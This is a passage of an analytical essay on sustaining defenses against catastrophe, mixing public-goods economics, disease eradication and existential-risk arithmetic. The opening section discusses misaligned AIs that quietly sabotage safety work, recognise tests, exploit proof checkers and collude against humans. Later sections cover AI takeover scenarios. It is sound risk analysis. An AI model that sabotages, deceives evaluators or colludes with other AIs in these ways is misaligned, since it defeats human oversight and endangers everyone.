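Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubted that an AI could do this undetected. The company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that many people would like OpenAI to do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI isn't doing what outside experts would rank first, but nobody concludes that the company is evil. He argued that misaligned AIs could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and the staff would never agree on what the gaps meant. Lukas Finnveden thought that a company united in pressing for the right defenses would do better than that, and Kokotajlo conceded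 that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which the leaders trusted their AI.

Testing the AI might not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which weakens the most direct way of measuring a defense. An AI might recognize a planted threat, unlike a guard who doesn't know which guns on the X-ray are planted. Proofs look more promising because a checker doesn't depend on the AI's intentions. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that a superintelligence would get around proofs too, by exploiting bugs in the checker or getting people to misunderstand what it had proved. That seems possible for a system far beyond human ability, but much less likely for the systems that now write patches.

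Many independent AI systems might prevent this kind of sabotage, since one honest system could expose the others' bad work or build what they withheld. Suppose each of five companies has a 30 percent chance of making a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent if their results are independent, but still 30 percent if they use the same methods and so succeed or fail together. Demski thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs in similar ways on similar data.

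Kokotajlo would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month lag hardly matters when it takes years to build enough factories and weapons to take over the world. He also thinks the slower, trustworthy AI is a reason not to merge every company's work into a single project.

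Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs would band together against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson saw no reason for them to prefer one another to people. He argued that any one of them could inform on the rest in return for a reward, and that humans could make their promises believable through courts and contracts, while an AI plotting to seize power had given others reason to doubt its promises. Finnveden accepted some of this, but he thought that people would probably not make such an offer even if it would work, and that if the AIs were much smarter than humans, nobody could judge which of them to believe.

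## Can a defended world last with no one in charge of it?

Even if honest AI systems could do all the upkeep, somebody would have to decide to run them and pay for them. With no one in charge, thousands of governments, firms and households make that decision separately, and much of what each pays for protects other people. Economists call such protection a public good, because people who paid nothing still benefit, and their benefit leaves no less for anyone else. People tend to supply too little of a public good, since each hopes others will pay. The size of the shortfall depends on how their efforts combine.

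### How efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security and illustrated them with city walls. Under the summation rule, everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on their total effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

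Suppose x units of effort cut the chance of a break-in to exp(−x). A firm that would lose v in a break-in and pays c per unit of effort does best to stop when exp(−x) = c/v. If a break-in would cost one firm 100 times as much as a unit of effort, it stops when the chance reaches 1 percent. A second firm, which would lose only five times the cost of a unit, stops at 20 percent. Under the summation rule, the first firm does all the work and the chance of a break-in is 1 percent. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance is 20 percent, and the first firm gains nothing by working harder than the second.

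Free riding can leave a group poorly protected even when every member has a lot to lose. If a hundred firms each stood to lose 100 times what a unit of effort costs, their voluntary efforts under the summation rule would still leave a 1 percent chance of a break-in. As a group, they would be better off spending more to cut that chance to 0.01 percent.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall tends to be smallest under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who slacks can lower their own protection at once, and largest under the best-shot rule. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported these predictions. But neglect can also spread under the weakest-link rule. If one firm lets its part of the wall crumble, the others waste money by keeping theirs high, so they do best to match it.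 In Varian's model, any shared level of effort is stable, from zero up to the level the least motivated member wants.

Large groups are also more likely to contain a neglectful member. If each member has a 5 percent chance of neglecting its part, the chance that none do is 60 percent for ten members and 0.6 percent for a hundred.

Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, nobody can safely leave it to others. If he is right, that motive should weaken in quiet years, when a missed duty usually has no consequence.

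Varian also modeled a contest between one defender and one attacker. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. This closely matches a defense-dominant world, where upkeep has to continue after attackers stop trying.

### Patching, screening and surveillance

Most real defenses mix the three rules, because each involves several jobs.

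| Job | Rule | What sets the level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch | Best-shot | The best repair anyone publishes |
| Installing patches inside one network | Weakest-link | The machine left unpatched longest |
| Reducing the number of computers that criminals can hijack to attack others | Summation | Everyone's patching together |
| Screening orders for DNA | Weakest-link | The least careful supplier |
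| Spotting an outbreak where it starts | Weakest-link | The clinics in the least-watched region |
| Identifying a new pathogen and designing a test | Best-shot | The best laboratory |

DNA screening is the purest weakest-link case in the table. Firms that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. If 19 of 20 suppliers check carefully, a determined buyer goes to the twentieth. The 19 still stop careless buyers and might alert the police to a determined one, but they pay for checks that a competitor skips, so a firm that screens only out of conscience may eventually question whether to continue.

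Outbreak surveillance becomes harder to sustain as it succeeds. *Guinea Worm Eradication*, a 2026 review of the campaign against a parasite people catch from drinking water, says surveillance matters more as cases become rarer. Villages have to keep looking for a disease that hardly anyone has, and in Chad the worm also infects dogs. A rich country can't do this from a distance, but it can pay local health workers to do it.

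The remedy for neglect also depends on the rule. Varian shows that under the summation rule, a court should fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply the amount that others lost. That doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because everyone has to take care, and people who expect full compensation for their losses have no reason to be careful. It is better to set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay. For DNA suppliers, this would mean a legal duty to screen, with inspectors placing test orders to see who complies.

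### Countries that answer to nobody

Nobody can impose such a duty on every country. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Scott Barrett asked whether countries can still eradicate a disease together. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because the disease survives if a single country fails to vaccinate enough people. Sometimes every country wants to eliminate the disease as long as all the others do, so they only need to reassure one another. In other cases, the last country with the disease would gain too little from eliminating it. If elimination would cost that country $50 million and save it $30 million, it will refuse unless somebody compels or pays it, even if the rest of the world would save $1 billion.

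Countries can rarely be forced to do their part. The World Health Organization can make recommendations and publicly name laggards, but it can't punish them, as Barrett notes in *Eradication versus control*. So rich countries usually have to pay, and with smallpox it was in their interest to. Barrett estimates that eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year. At a 3 percent discount rate this is worth $5 billion, or 50 times the total international funding, so the US would have come out far ahead even if it had paid for everything itself.

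The money was still hard to raise. The first budget passed the World Health Assembly by only two votes, and cash gifts from all donors together averaged less than $200,000 a year for the first seven years. Barrett suggests that the US held back because it hoped others would share the cost. He also thinks the savings were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Theory suggests that free riding should not have been a problem, yet success was not inevitable, according to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007). Some of the weak links were poor countries, including India, that had tried to eliminate smallpox alone and failed because they lacked the expertise.

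A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* describes the same reluctance over goods that one strong country could supply alone. Leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that can afford it.

Upkeep is harder to finance than eradication because countries can never stop paying for it. Countries are also tempted to rely on each other's efforts, as parents are tempted to rely on other children's vaccinations. When one country suppresses a disease, its neighbors import fewer cases and have less reason to vaccinate. Barrett therefore expects countries to do too little to control disease.

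He also argues that rich countries free of measles gain nothing directly by paying for measles control in poor ones, so such payments are aid. That is true only while their own defenses hold. When vaccination rates fell in North America, every imported case mattered again. But his model may underestimate how well countries can maintain their defenses, since many rich countries kept measles out for decades while it circulated elsewhere.

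### A promise weakened by competition

A defense can also weaken because its owner is afraid of falling behind competitors. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep pace with the models' dangers. Under a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

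Varian's weakest-link model explains this better than complacency does, since Anthropic has continued to warn that AI could be extremely dangerous. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, one company's pause protects nobody for long and loses it business, so its best option is to be only as careful as the least careful company that can keep up. A company that expects to influence its rivals by staying at the frontier can make this choice and still believe it is acting responsibly.

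Drills and reminders of old disasters help people who have forgotten a danger, but they do little for a company that remembers it and doubts its rivals will stop. That company needs a law or an agreement that binds its rivals too.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, disputes part of this account. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he rejected the idea that AI developers all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. If he is right, some companies would race even if they could trust everyone else to stop, and an agreement would be harder to reach. He has an interest in how people judge Anthropic, but his point doesn't depend on its motives.

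### The odds over centuries

A small risk adds up if it never falls. Suppose a defended world has a 20 percent chance of a serious lapse in each decade, and that one lapse in ten leads to a catastrophe from which civilization can't recover. The risk of such a catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent a decade. The chance of avoiding one is 0.98¹⁰, about 82 percent, over a century and 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13 percent, over a thousand years. The numbers are invented, but with any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival eventually falls toward zero.

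The result is very different if the risk keeps falling.

| Risk, starting at 2 percent a decade | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 82% | 13% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each decade | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| Halves each decade | 96% | 96% | 96% |

When each decade's risk is small, the chance of survival is roughly exp(−R), where R is the sum of the risks over all decades. If the risk starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, R is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... percent, which never exceeds 4 percent. If the risk stays at 2 percent, R grows without limit and the chance of survival falls toward zero.

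The philosopher Toby Ord named this goal existential security in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines it as a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny. *What is existential security*, an essay that collects the relevant passages, quotes his example. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord treats the total risk over all centuries as a budget that each generation should use sparingly.

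The essay adds that the risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is already tiny. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

Better upkeep alone could hardly keep halving the risk. Within a century, it would have to cut the chance of a lapse from 20 percent a decade to about 0.02 percent. That is about one lapse every 50,000 years, and no institution has lasted even 5,000. Most of the reduction would have to come from making lapses less harmful, with built-in defenses that survive neglect, or from removing threats altogether. Ord is more hopeful. He thinks research, wiser institutions and a habit of patience can lower the risk in many later centuries at once, and that new dangers may stop appearing if technology reaches a limit.

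The 13 percent figure is also too precise. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8 percent a decade, which still averages 2 percent. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 82 percent at the lower risk and 2 percent at the higher one, which averages to 42 percent. Uncertainty about the risk makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests, because the world may turn out to be safer than people assumed.

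### One guardian or many

Some people think only a decisive actor can lower the risk enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if technology made mass destruction easy, the world would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance to survive. He acknowledged that these powers could lead to tyranny. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act starts from a similar fear.

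In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that people learn to make advanced AI follow orders. In his scenario, nobody sabotages every rival project, because that would be bloody and might start a nuclear war, so the technology spreads. Eventually someone tells an AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He thinks a handful of governments with such AI systems could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely.

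One commenter saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could also win by acting first, so a pivotal act must be feasible. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both attackers and well-meaning groups, but he thought decent people would hesitate, leaving the first move to the worst actor. He hopes the leading governments will jointly declare and enforce a moratorium, which would still put a coalition in charge.

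Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, believes great powers can stay independent and safe. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that advanced AI could help them build defensive weapons in large numbers and verify that rivals aren't preparing to attack. He gives each side 95 points if both choose defense. A side that dominates the other gets 100 and the loser gets −100, so successful cheating gains only five points. If inspectors catch the cheat, both sides return to an arms race, which is worth 0 on average if each is equally likely to win. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 95 percent of the time, so inspectors can deter it by catching just over one attempt in twenty.

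Drexler concedes that his numbers may undervalue how much a ruler would enjoy crushing an enemy. If a ruler valued domination at 200 points, the arms race would be worth 50 points on average, and inspectors would have to catch about 70 percent of attempts. The peace would also last only as long as governments kept paying for the inspections and believing the results.

A single guardian could also grow complacent. It would have no rivals to keep it alert, and perhaps no outsiders free to publish its failures. The screwworm barrier, which depended mainly on one funder, suggests what can happen. An AI guardian wouldn't get bored, but its goals could be subtly wrong, or the people directing it could lose interest in the danger. One of Herd's commenters worried that a mistake in such a system's values might be impossible to correct, and said nobody had foreseen the industrial revolution changing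 the climate.

Whether many defenders are safer than one depends on how far the harm from a lapse spreads. Suppose a single guardian has a 20 percent chance of a lapse each decade, and so does each of ten independent regions without a guardian. At least one region will lapse in 89 percent of decades, but all ten will lapse together only about once in ten million decades. If a gap anywhere endangers everyone, as with DNA screening, the guardian is much safer. If a lapse harms only the region responsible, as with flood walls, ten regions are safer because the others survive to help. Air filters are in between, since a city that neglects them can still infect its neighbors.

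Real regions would buy the same AI products and cut their budgets in the same recessions, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and joint failures would be far more common than one in ten million. Still, the example suggests that a few weakest-link jobs may need a worldwide rule, while households and cities can handle most of the rest. Drexler suggests that AI could do one such job by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and stopping anyone from making a pandemic organism, but he acknowledges that this degree of control brings dystopian possibilities to mind.

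A guardian would also have to keep the world safe over the long run. If it cut the risk from 2 percent a decade to 0.1 percent and kept it there, the chance of surviving a thousand years would rise from 13 to 90 percent, but the chance of surviving ten thousand years would be 37 percent.

### A defended period as a bridge

A defended world doesn't have to last forever if something more permanent can replace it. Karnofsky's writing on how companies should deploy powerful AI points this way. He separates building the first very capable AI systems safely from the later task of keeping anyone else from deploying dangerous ones. For the later task, developers who are ahead could use their safe systems to strengthen defenses, improve safety research and help governments monitor the most dangerous projects, though he doesn't like to call this a pivotal act. Buterin also looks beyond hardening in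 *My techno-optimism*, where he suggests that people might eventually merge with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces, so that they no longer depend on the goodwill of a separate and stronger mind.

If the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a decade, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 94 percent, so a defense that would probably fail within a thousand years can be good enough for a generation. Whether it lasts long enough depends on how quickly the replacement arrives. If the replacement takes 50 years on average and a catastrophe takes 500, the chance that the replacement comes first is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.002), or about 91 percent. If the replacement also takes 500 years, the chance is 50 percent.

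Complacency threatens this plan even if filters and patches are kept up, because a government that feels safe may see no reason to fund the search for better defenses. The search is a best-shot good, since one country's discovery would serve everyone, and Hirshleifer's analysis suggests that free riding does the most harm to goods of this kind. A replacement may also bring its own risks, and people who have been safe for thirty years might reasonably hesitate to give up a defense that works.
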